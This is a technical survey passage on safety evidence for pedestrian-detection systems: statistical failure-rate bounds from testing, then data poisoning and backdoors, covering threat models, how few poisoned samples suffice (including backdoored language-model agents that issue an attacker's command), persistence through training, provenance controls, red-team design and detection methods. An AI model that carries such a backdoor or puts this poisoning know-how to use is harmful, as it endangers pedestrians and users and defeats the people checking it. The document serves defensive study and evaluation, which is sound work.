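Once the trials are independent, their number limits what a developer can claim. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that it passes n independent trials without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough trials to make this chance at most 5%:

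(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

After n trials without failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 47,000 trials.

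The 95% confidence level describes the test: a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would complete 30,000 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. This limit applies only if the model was chosen before the test. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and they fail on different images. There is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one version passes, and reporting only that one would support a false claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

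### Counting recordings instead of frames

Misses tend to cluster within a recording, so its frames are not independent trials. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of samples by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of samples in each cluster and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. For 30,000 frames in clips of 100 with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 594. The bound on the miss rate that the developer can claim rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

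| Correlation within a clip | Effective sample size | Zero-failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 594 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 1% |

Engineers cannot estimate the correlation within clips from a test without failures, because every outcome is the same. They can estimate it from earlier tests that had failures, but the cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count each clip as one trial. SMIRK's final test used only three human figures, so it gives little evidence of how the miss rate varies from person to person.

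*PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how ignoring clustering affects an upper bound on a malaria detector's error rate on degraded images, using about 3,600 cells from some 30 slides. Treating the cells as independent gave a bound of 5.4% at a nominal 95% confidence level, but when the slides were divided afresh 200 times, the bound held in only 40 of the splits. Treating each slide as one observation gave a bound of 25.2%, which held in all 200. Only more slides could have lowered this bound much.

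Driving datasets have the same shortage of independent recordings. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied car detectors that use lidar and discard uncertain detections. They asked whether a cut-off that kept false detections below a limit in one condition, such as clear weather, still did so in another, such as rain. Of the 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when Patel and Jung counted frames, but only five did when they counted recordings.

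By one calculation, a limit of 1% requires at least 299 failure-free recordings in each condition to choose the cut-off and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings in total, and the KITTI validation data come from 45 recordings.

### Bounds for each group and condition

A low upper bound on the overall miss rate can hide a much higher bound for a small group. Suppose a detector passes 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, and 60 of them involve wheelchair users. At 95% confidence, the test rules out an overall miss rate above about 1 in 10,000 (3/30,000), but for wheelchair users it rules out only rates above about 1 in 20 (3/60). Each group relevant to a hazard therefore needs its own bound and enough encounters to support it.

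Making several claims at once requires more data for each. If a safety case relies on ten bounds, each with a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 40%. Patel and Jung advise dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of claims. If there is one claim for each of ten groups, the permitted chance falls to 0.5% per claim. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 then takes about 5,300 failure-free encounters per group instead of 3,000.

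Each kind of error also needs its own bound. In Patel and Jung's frame counts, the cut-offs that still met the 1% limit on false detections in a new condition discarded at least 71% of the correct detections. A braking system could similarly meet a strict limit on ghost braking by ignoring most pedestrians.

To claim an overall failure rate, developers need either a random sample of actual use or the known frequency of each condition. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night. A test set with 5% night encounters gives a miss rate of about 0.2%, but if 30% of encounters in use happen at night, the real rate is 0.67%. A developer who knows the 30% figure can test day and night separately and weight the results. Without it, the developer should claim only the upper bound on the miss rate in the worst condition, which holds for any mix of day and night as long as the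 encounters tested within each condition resemble those in use.

Ashmore and colleagues note that a verification set may include cases chosen to check a particular point. These cases help find faults, but developers should report them separately because their frequency in the test set is artificial.

### Failure rates too low to test

Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an impractical amount of testing. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. With the fleets of the time, this would have taken tens or hundreds of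 years.

Fleets have grown since then, but Waymo's 100 million autonomous miles by early 2026 were still well short of 275 million. Tesla's 9 billion miles were supervised, so the human drivers could have prevented failures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also points out that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version that produced them.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied to the RAND report that manufacturers could count crashes instead of deaths. About 1 million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. This is a practical way to demonstrate a crash rate, but it supports a claim about deaths only if the autonomous car's crashes are no deadlier than human drivers' crashes. That would not hold for a car that avoided other vehicles but failed to detect pedestrians.

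This problem predates autonomous cars. In 1993 Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such software needs. For example, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood similarly found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore partly defended quantification in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), arguing that it is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in all.

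Simulation can supply more trials, but its results are only as reliable as the simulator. Engineers can also strengthen a claim with prior evidence, redundancy and monitored release.

### Prior evidence

An assessor who already has good reasons to trust a system can test it less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much less, using a conservative form of Bayesian inference. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 10% probability is that the car is slightly worse than a human driver, because that is the hardest case to detect by road testing.

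The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. Driving n miles without a failure multiplies the odds by about e^(nd), where d is the difference between the two failure rates, 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Setting this factor equal to 2.1 gives about 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the odds have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

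The weak point is the justification for the 90% starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the verification of simple safety subsystems and on the record of similar products. It matters more when test runs may be correlated. Salako and Zhao showed in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) that if an assessor starts with too little confidence and doubts that the runs are independent, even favourable results eventually reduce confidence in the system.

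Updating a model also weakens the evidence collected before the update. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model after 69 million fatality-free miles and is 99% confident that the new version is no worse. By the same method, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the manufacturer is only 80% confident, the new version needs 170 million, far more than the original version did.

### Redundancy

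If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. A few thousand trials of each sensor could then support a claim that would otherwise take 3 million trials. But if the radar misses 5% of the pedestrians the camera misses, perhaps children behind parked vans, both sensors will miss 1 pedestrian in 20,000. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates.

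The effect of redundancy also depends on how engineers connect the parts. Because SMIRK's camera system acts only on a radar report, the car does not brake if either one misses a pedestrian. This reduces ghost braking but causes more missed pedestrians. To reduce misses, either sensor must be able to trigger the brakes alone, which would cause more false alarms.

A different design uses a separate channel to check the main system's decisions and switch to a simple fallback, such as a safe stop. If this channel doesn't use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods, and that verification can provide some of the prior confidence that Zhao and colleagues require.

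### Monitored release

Manufacturers can also release a system gradually and keep measuring it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method in which a conservative prediction of failure-free operation limits each stage of deployment. Safe operation during one stage improves the prediction, which allows the next stage to be larger. The public is still exposed to a system that has not been shown to meet its final safety target, but exposure is lowest in the early stages, when there is little evidence of safety.

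The method requires detailed records. Salako and Muhammad found that logs which count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them conservatively. For emergency braking, the log has to record missed pedestrians separately from ghost braking. Engineers also have trouble telling whether the car needed to brake, because braking changes what happens next. They have to estimate what would have happened without it, and the estimate depends on their model of how the car and other road users would have moved.

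### Bounds that hold in operation

A developer has made progress when the error bounds it states in advance from sealed test sets hold in later operation as often as their confidence level implies. Bounds from current methods often fail this test even on existing data. The cell-level bound in He and colleagues' study failed in most splits. Across Roth's 2,047 datasets, the 95% confidence intervals that practitioners usually report for cross-validation were right only 55% of the time.

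To test the criterion, developers of 100 different systems could each file one 95% upper bound on their system's failure rate with an outside body before release, along with their definitions of a trial, a failure and the operating conditions. Independent reviewers would later estimate each failure rate from a random sample of non-adversarial operation. A reasonable target is for at least 91 bounds to hold. If each bound had a 95% chance of holding, the 100 bounds would meet this target about 97% of the time, but if each had an 80% chance, they would almost never meet it. Each bound would also have to be low enough for the hazard, since a bound of 25% would be useless for emergency braking even if it always held.

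To confirm a rate near 1 in 10,000, the reviewers, like the developers, would need tens of thousands of independent encounters. The labels would also have to include pedestrians the car never detected. A first trial should therefore use claims of about 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

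## How poisoned data get in, and how to keep them out

The failure bounds from a sealed test assume that nobody has tampered with the training data. A detector with a backdoor can pass such a test without a miss, because the trigger rarely appears in the test images. So engineers also need to know who could have altered the data, and to limit what those people can do.

### What the attacker can change, knows and wants

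A threat model describes an attacker's abilities, knowledge and aims. Engineers need one to judge any defence, because no defence works against an attacker who controls everything.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) assumes an outside attacker who can post text on the web but knows nothing about the model's design, its other data or its later training. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane et al., 2026) considers hospital insiders, such as radiology technicians, who can add or change data samples as part of their jobs but cannot access the training code. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the training run itself, which can happen when a company pays someone else to train its model.

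Most attackers in this research want the model to keep its ordinary accuracy, because developers would not release an inaccurate model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) point out in *Mithridates* that a backdoor is not always worth planting, because someone who can show the camera a large printed pattern can often fool a model that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor is more useful when the trigger is small or ordinary.

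Ordinary triggers also endanger bystanders. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a model that predicts how a road scene will develop, using a delivery rider in a yellow helmet as the trigger. Riders who knew nothing about the attack would set it off, so the attacker would not need to be there.

### Kinds of poisoning

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes between poisoning that lowers accuracy, poisoning aimed at particular inputs, and backdoors. The table applies these categories to the pedestrian detector and divides backdoors by whether the labels are visibly wrong.

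| Kind | Example | What ordinary checks show |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers accuracy | Thousands of boxes are in the wrong place | Test scores fall |
| Aimed at one input | The detector misses people at one particular crossing | Nothing, unless the test includes that crossing |
| Backdoor with wrong labels | People in a certain T-shirt have no box | Normal test scores, but a reviewer may notice the missing boxes |
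| Backdoor with correct labels | The images teach the trigger, but every box is right | Normal test scores and no label errors |

*ODPure* (2026) describes how a backdoor can make a detector misclassify an object, miss it, or report one that isn't there.

Deliberately wrong labels can look like careless mistakes. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) used footage of volunteers with a box drawn around everyone except the person wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear. Each image looks to a reviewer like the ordinary oversights that Penquitt and colleagues found in KITTI. *TransCAB* (2022) presents a detector backdoor that uses correct annotations, so even a perfect label audit would not find it.

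### Routes into a dataset

Anyone can add to scraped data by putting files on the web. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can swap the image after the publisher has checked it.

Labelling contractors can usually change labels but not images. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply data for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). They add that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning the web. This route deserves attention for pedestrian detectors, because people label much of the footage and leaving out the box around a pedestrian takes no technical skill.

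When a fleet of cars uploads images for training, an attacker can stage scenes in front of the cameras. The images are genuine, so an attacker who wants the model to miss people would probably also need to influence the labels. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a medical version in which 200 to 500 recruits give doctors scripted histories over 12 to 18 months, and hospitals later train models on the records. They estimate the cost at up to $200,000, but have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent. Federated learning makes uploads harder to check, because each hospital or car trains on its own data and sends back only changes to the model. The central team never sees the samples.

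A third-party dataset may be a copy that someone altered and republished. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

Pretrained models are a separate route because the developers who use them may never see the training data. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *DETOUR* that developers commonly fine-tune detectors downloaded from the internet because training one from scratch takes a lot of computing power. An attacker may not need data at all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, although other advanced models could spot the edits. Perfect records of a developer's own dataset would not reveal this kind of tampering in a downloaded model.

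### How little poison suffices

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They added poisoned documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large datasets safer.

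Hu and colleagues planted a more harmful backdoor in agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which a user might type for ordinary reasons. The finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command in 50.9% of attempts on average. When given 32 attempts at each prompt, it issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts.

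Larger models were more vulnerable, even though every model trained on the same amount of text. The 32-attempt figure was 13.1% for agents with 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% for those with 1.7 billion. But results varied widely between training runs, from 24% to 84% across the three runs at 1.7 billion.

The figure for the largest agent was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. In one series of single runs, cutting the number of poisoned documents from 500,000 to 2,500 lowered the figure from 20.0% to 1.4%. Some backdoors therefore need more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues tested whether the model produced gibberish directly after pretraining, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor had to survive later training and produce a specific command.

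For an agent, it is sensible to count an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts, because a single malicious command can cause harm. Hiding a pedestrian is harder, because the detector has to miss the person in many consecutive frames. An attack success rate measured on single images is therefore a poor guide to whether the car would brake.

Studies of vision systems usually report poison as a share of the data. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023), an attack on a person detector succeeded 57.5% of the time with 1% poison, 78.3% with 2% and 85.0% with 5%, but the attacker also altered the training process. *BadDreamer* tested 2.5% and 5% poison. Its trigger, a rider in a yellow helmet, corrupted the planned driving in 86.2% of cases. A rider in blue also did so in 24.6% of cases, so tests with many ordinary riders might reveal a problem.

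Attacks on models that combine vision with language or robot control need similar shares of poisoned data. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers which did poorly at 1% poison worked consistently at about 5%. *State Backdoor* (2026) needed 10% to succeed more than 90% of the time on a robot-control model. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) designed an attack for 1% poison, partly because raising the share in earlier attacks often made the robot worse at its normal tasks, which a developer might notice.

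It is unclear how these percentages apply to a large driving dataset. One per cent of a million images is 10,000, which would be hard for one contractor to add unnoticed. But a few hundred might be enough if the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for text.

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care systems, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. They report success rates of 70–95% for image classifiers of the kind used in radiology. However, much of this evidence comes from general benchmarks, such as collections of everyday photographs, and only some from medical images. It shows that this type of network is vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence that a hospital's finished system is.

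### Persistence through later training

Later training on clean data does not always remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained their poisoned agents in three further stages: imitation of good examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. In the largest agent, the backdoor's 32-attempt success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so developers could not have detected the backdoor from those scores.

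Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work at Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods also failed to remove backdoors. Souly and colleagues had a slightly more hopeful result. When they continued pretraining on clean text alone, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data.

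Dunnett and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor from detectors by fine-tuning them on 50 or 100 clean images of traffic signs. In most cases, the attack still hid more than 40% of signs carrying the trigger. Fine-tuning on so few images is therefore unreliable, though a manufacturer could use far more, which might still remove the backdoor.

### From the laboratory to the road

Triggers that work on digital images often fail in front of a real camera. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoor with a coloured patch in the top-left corner of each image. The patch worked up to 87% of the time at its original size and position, but smaller patches trained the same way averaged only about 4% when the researchers moved them across the whole image. They then designed an attack without this weakness, using a mug as the trigger, so defenders cannot rely on the failure of earlier attacks for lasting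 protection.

Dunnett and colleagues tested their backdoors on photographs of real road signs with a physical trigger attached. Attacks that altered only the training data hid 36–51% of the signs from YOLOv5, the network that SMIRK uses, but less than 8% from another detector, Faster R-CNN. When the attacker also controlled training, the success rate was 60–85% across four detectors. The team concluded that poisoning data alone is an unreliable way to hide objects from detectors. Outsourced training therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as outsourced data.

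They also found that reported success rates can exaggerate the danger. In one attack, Faster R-CNN gave 94% of the real signs the attacker's false class, but it also gave 99% of the signs their correct class, because a detector can draw two boxes around one object. Similarly, a car that brakes for any pedestrian box would still brake if an attack added a false box but left the pedestrian box in place.

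*Dangerous Cloaking* is evidence that poisoned data alone can sometimes make a detector miss people. In most filmed scenes, the detector missed people wearing the bear T-shirt nearly 100% of the time. One likely reason is that the poisoned images showed real people in the real shirt, so the attack did not have to transfer from a digital patch to a physical object. Only three volunteers took part, and nobody has shown that the attack would work with a manufacturer's much larger dataset.

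Attacks on deployed safety-critical systems remain hypothetical in this literature. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote in 2023 that there were no publicly known backdoor attacks on production models, and Abtahi and colleagues state that their eight health-care scenarios are projections, not documented incidents. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, since a crash caused by a backdoor could be mistaken for an ordinary missed detection. According to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), health-care sector guidance from November 2025 already lists model poisoning and data corruption among the threats that medical devices must be defended against.

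Attacks on the software supply chain, by contrast, do happen. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents contained code that stole users' login credentials. The attackers tampered with program code, not training data, but developers also download datasets and models from public sites.

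### Controls on origin and integrity

The first control is source selection. A team that records its own drives and knows its suppliers avoids files posted by strangers on the web. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. Excluding public footage reduces coverage, because it may be the only source of some rare scenes. As a compromise, a team can use such footage only to identify missing scenes, then stage and record them.

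Signed hashes protect data after collection. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single pixel changes the code. The supplier signs the hash with a private key, so an attacker who replaces the file cannot forge a matching signature. Checking the signature therefore reveals tampering in storage or transit, including images swapped at old web addresses. It cannot reveal poisoning that happened before the supplier signed the file, such as a contractor leaving out a box.

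A hash protects data only if someone checks it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four widely used coding agents. The agents requested a plug-in by the hash of its reviewed version but never checked that the code they received matched that hash. The safest time to check training data is when the training program loads each file. Resizing or relabelling an image changes its hash, so the team needs a new signed hash after each approved change.

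Access control limits what each person can alter. An annotator might be able to edit labels only on assigned images, with a different person approving the changes. Someone who steals one account then cannot rewrite the whole dataset, but insiders can still misuse the access their jobs require, which is the main threat Abtahi and colleagues describe.

To set a suitable limit on each contributor, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest measuring the smallest share of poisoned data that makes a model learn a backdoor. Engineers test a backdoor that is deliberately easy to learn, assuming that any realistic one would need more poison. If the threshold is 0.5% of 200,000 images, or 1,000 images, and no annotator can label more than 200, an attacker needs at least five accounts. A team should repeat the measurement as its dataset grows, since the threshold might be a number of images instead of a percentage.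 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also raised models' resistance to several types of attack three- to fivefold by changing training settings, with a slight loss of accuracy.

Change logs record who added or altered each sample, and when. They don't directly prevent poisoning, but if investigators find 20 suspicious images from one account, they can use the logs to find everything else that account added or altered, remove it and retrain the model. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would often take 6 to 12 months to notice poisoning, so a team should keep its logs for as long as any model trained on the data is in use. It should also store the logs where the people whose changes they record cannot edit them.

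### Content filters and separate suppliers

Content filtering looks for poison in the samples, using rules or the statistical detectors that the next section examines. It can catch crude attacks from a source that passed every earlier control, but it has to find nearly all the poison. If 100 poisoned documents are harmless and 250 are enough for an attack to succeed, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a filter that removes 90% of 2,500 planted documents still leaves enough for the attack. It would have to remove 96% to leave only 100, or 99.6% if the attacker planted 25,000.

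Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was also the hardest to filter. Documents that stated the malicious rule in ordinary prose had a 92.7% success rate, while imitations of complete conversations, which a filter could detect by their format, reached only 3.2%.

Checking each supplier's data separately makes small attacks easier to detect. If one of 50 hospitals supplies 20,000 images and 250 of them are poisoned, those 250 are 0.025% of the combined million images but 1.25% of that hospital's. When the images are labeled for detecting people, the team can also train a detector on the other suppliers' data and use it to look for people that one supplier didn't draw a box around. This may expose a backdoor that uses wrong labels, but not one that uses correct labels.

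A stronger form of isolation is to train a separate detector on each supplier's data and combine their outputs by vote. With nine suppliers, the car brakes if at least five detectors detect a pedestrian. One poisoned supplier controls a single vote, so it can change the result only when the other eight are split four to four. This guarantee holds for any trigger, provided that the suppliers do not share data, contractors or a pretrained model. However, each detector learns from only about a ninth of the data, and the car has to run all nine. Close votes are also most likely for half-hidden pedestrians, who are the hardest to detect.

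### A red-team test with realistic access

Progress on this problem would mean that every training sample traces to an accountable source and that skilled attackers with realistic access fail to plant a working backdoor.

Each sample and each pretrained model needs a record of who supplied, labelled and changed it. Software can check that the records exist, and auditors can ask the named sources to confirm a random selection. If 299 randomly selected records all prove correct, auditors can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all the records are accurate. A million images could still include 250 with false records, so an audit alone is not enough.

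For the second part, organisers would hire independent red teams and give each the access that one real outsider or insider would have, such as a labelling account or a single supplier's contribution. A team succeeds if the finished detector passes its normal tests but misses more than half of the pedestrians carrying the trigger in staged recordings. If none of 59 independent attempts succeeds, the organisers can say with 95% confidence that an attempt of this kind has less than a 5% chance of working. They should also give one team full control of the data and training, because if that team fails too, the other failures may only mean that the attackers lacked skill.

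Each attempt requires a training run, so organisers will be tempted to use a small model. This could make the data controls look better than they are, because Hu and colleagues found that the same poison had much less effect on their smaller models.

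## Finding poisoned samples in a dataset

Controls on where data comes from cannot stop a contractor who is authorized to change it, so engineers also search the data for poison. A reviewer may not notice the trigger, but the attack only works if a model trained on the poisoned samples learns it. Most detectors therefore train a model on the suspect dataset and look for samples that the model handles unusually. Each detector assumes that poison differs from clean data in a particular way, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to design poison that violates it.

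Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. To use them on a pedestrian dataset, engineers could cut the images into crops labelled "pedestrian" or "background". If an attacker has left out the boxes around people in a certain T-shirt, the poisoned samples will be among the background crops, so engineers have to include crops from the unlabelled parts of each image.

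### Spectral signatures

Before a neural network chooses a label, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that training amplifies the trigger in these features, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label. Their algorithm treats each class separately:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset and record the features of every sample in the class.
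2. Subtract the class average from each sample's features.
3. Find the direction in which the centred features vary most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Score each sample by the square of its projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned samples expected, and retrain from scratch.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In the worst case, the algorithm missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. Even so, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 2.0% after retraining, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The method failed when they applied it to the pixels instead of the features.

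The underlying theory requires poison to make up less than half of the class and to have clearly different features on average. If ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, the algorithm can separate the groups when

(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 77σ apart with 0.1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work with a smaller gap. The formula still shows why small amounts of poison are harder to find. They add little to the overall variation, so the top direction may reflect something else, such as the difference between day and night.

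*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the score. It flags samples that score well above the class average, which avoids having to guess how many are poisoned.

### Activation clustering

A network can give a poisoned sample and a clean one the same label for different reasons. If an attacker has put stickers on stop signs and labelled them as speed limits, the network learns to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit, but it recognises a real speed-limit sign by the sign's own features. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for these poisoned and clean groups in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They record the output of the network's last hidden layer for each sample, sort the samples by label, and compress each record to ten numbers. Then they split each class in two using k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number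 of centres.

K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so engineers have to decide whether the smaller one is poison. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to decide:

- **Size.** A small group is suspicious. Clean classes split fairly evenly, with 70/30 as the most uneven result.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how distinct the groups are. Poisoned classes scored 0.09 to 0.33 and clean ones 0.07 to 0.11, so the ranges overlap slightly.
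- **Retraining.** Engineers train a new model without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If the new model recognises most of the "speed limits" as stop signs, the group is probably poison.

Retraining was the most reliable test, but it takes an extra training run for each suspect group.

The method found nearly all the poison in handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, but poison made up about 10% to 33% of the target class in these tests. With traffic signs, the researchers could not plant a working backdoor when they poisoned 10% of the class or less. The tests therefore provide little evidence about newer attacks that need only a few hundred samples in a very large dataset. The method also fails if poison does not form its own group. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that features separate poorly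 when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

### Learning speed

A simple trigger is easier to learn than the appearance of a pedestrian because the trigger looks similar in every poisoned image and always predicts the same label. A network tends to learn it early, so Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a method from 2021, flags the samples whose error falls fastest at the start of training.

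In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same tendency without flagging any samples. They add a shortcut of a few layers that runs from the input to the classifier, alongside the main network. Early in training, under five attacks, the shortcut learned the backdoor better than the main network did and the ordinary classes less well. Extra terms in the training objective then push the two branches to learn different things. After training, engineers delete the shortcut, which should remove the backdoor.

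This approach needs no clean reference data, but it assumes that the trigger is simpler than the ordinary task. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut may learn a complex trigger slowly, which gives the main network a chance to learn it instead, so they add another training term to prevent this. The method is well suited to a trigger like a fixed square in the corner of an image, but may not be suited to one like a yellow helmet seen from many angles.

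### Tests on X-rays and photographs

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (September 2026) shows how sharply detection can fail. The study used CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays with 4,708 training images. The attack put a white square in a corner of some images and changed their labels to the attacker's target class. The study poisoned 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of each dataset and trained five models per dataset at each level, for 40 runs in total.

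The table gives average results. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Poison in whole dataset | Poison in target class | Poison caught by clustering | Spectral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
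| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images containing the trigger, but clustering detected none of the poisoned samples and the spectral score performed close to random guessing. Combining the two scores did not help because both had failed.

The methods probably failed because half of the target class was poisoned, since the attack added 5,000 images to a class of 5,000. To avoid flagging clean classes, the study ignored the smaller group whenever it exceeded 35% of its class, and this rule probably suppressed every flag. The study did not explain why the spectral method failed, but the formulas in Tran and colleagues' proof suggest a reason. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, the class average lies ε of the way from the clean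 average to the poisoned average. With 5% poison, the clean average is 0.05 of that gap from the class average and the poisoned average is 0.95 of it, so poisoned samples get much higher scores. At 50%, both averages are half the gap away in opposite directions, and squaring the projection removes the difference in direction.

Spectral signatures had lower AUROCs on the X-rays instead because the study converted each image's score to a rank within its class, so the most unusual images of a clean class ranked as high as the poisoned ones. At 10% poison, even a detector that put every poisoned image at the top of its class could reach an AUROC of only about 0.90. Spectral signatures reached 0.894, so they separated the poisoned X-rays almost perfectly. The equivalent ceiling for CIFAR-10 is about 0.78, so spectral signatures did fail there, with an AUROC of 0.545.

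An attack this large would be easy to notice in a balanced dataset, since the target class had 10,000 images and the others about 4,400 each, but driving data have no expected class sizes to compare against. Clustering also produced false positives on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. It flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in two of the five runs and none in the other three, although the runs differed only in their random starting points.

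### Certified detection

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests each sample separately instead of comparing it with the rest of its class. Random noise changes a model's prediction for an ordinary image, but a strong trigger tends to keep the prediction steady. The method, randomized probability perturbation, first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data. It then makes three noisy copies of each sample, records the largest change in any class's probability for each copy, and averages the three changes. It flags samples whose average change is unusually small.

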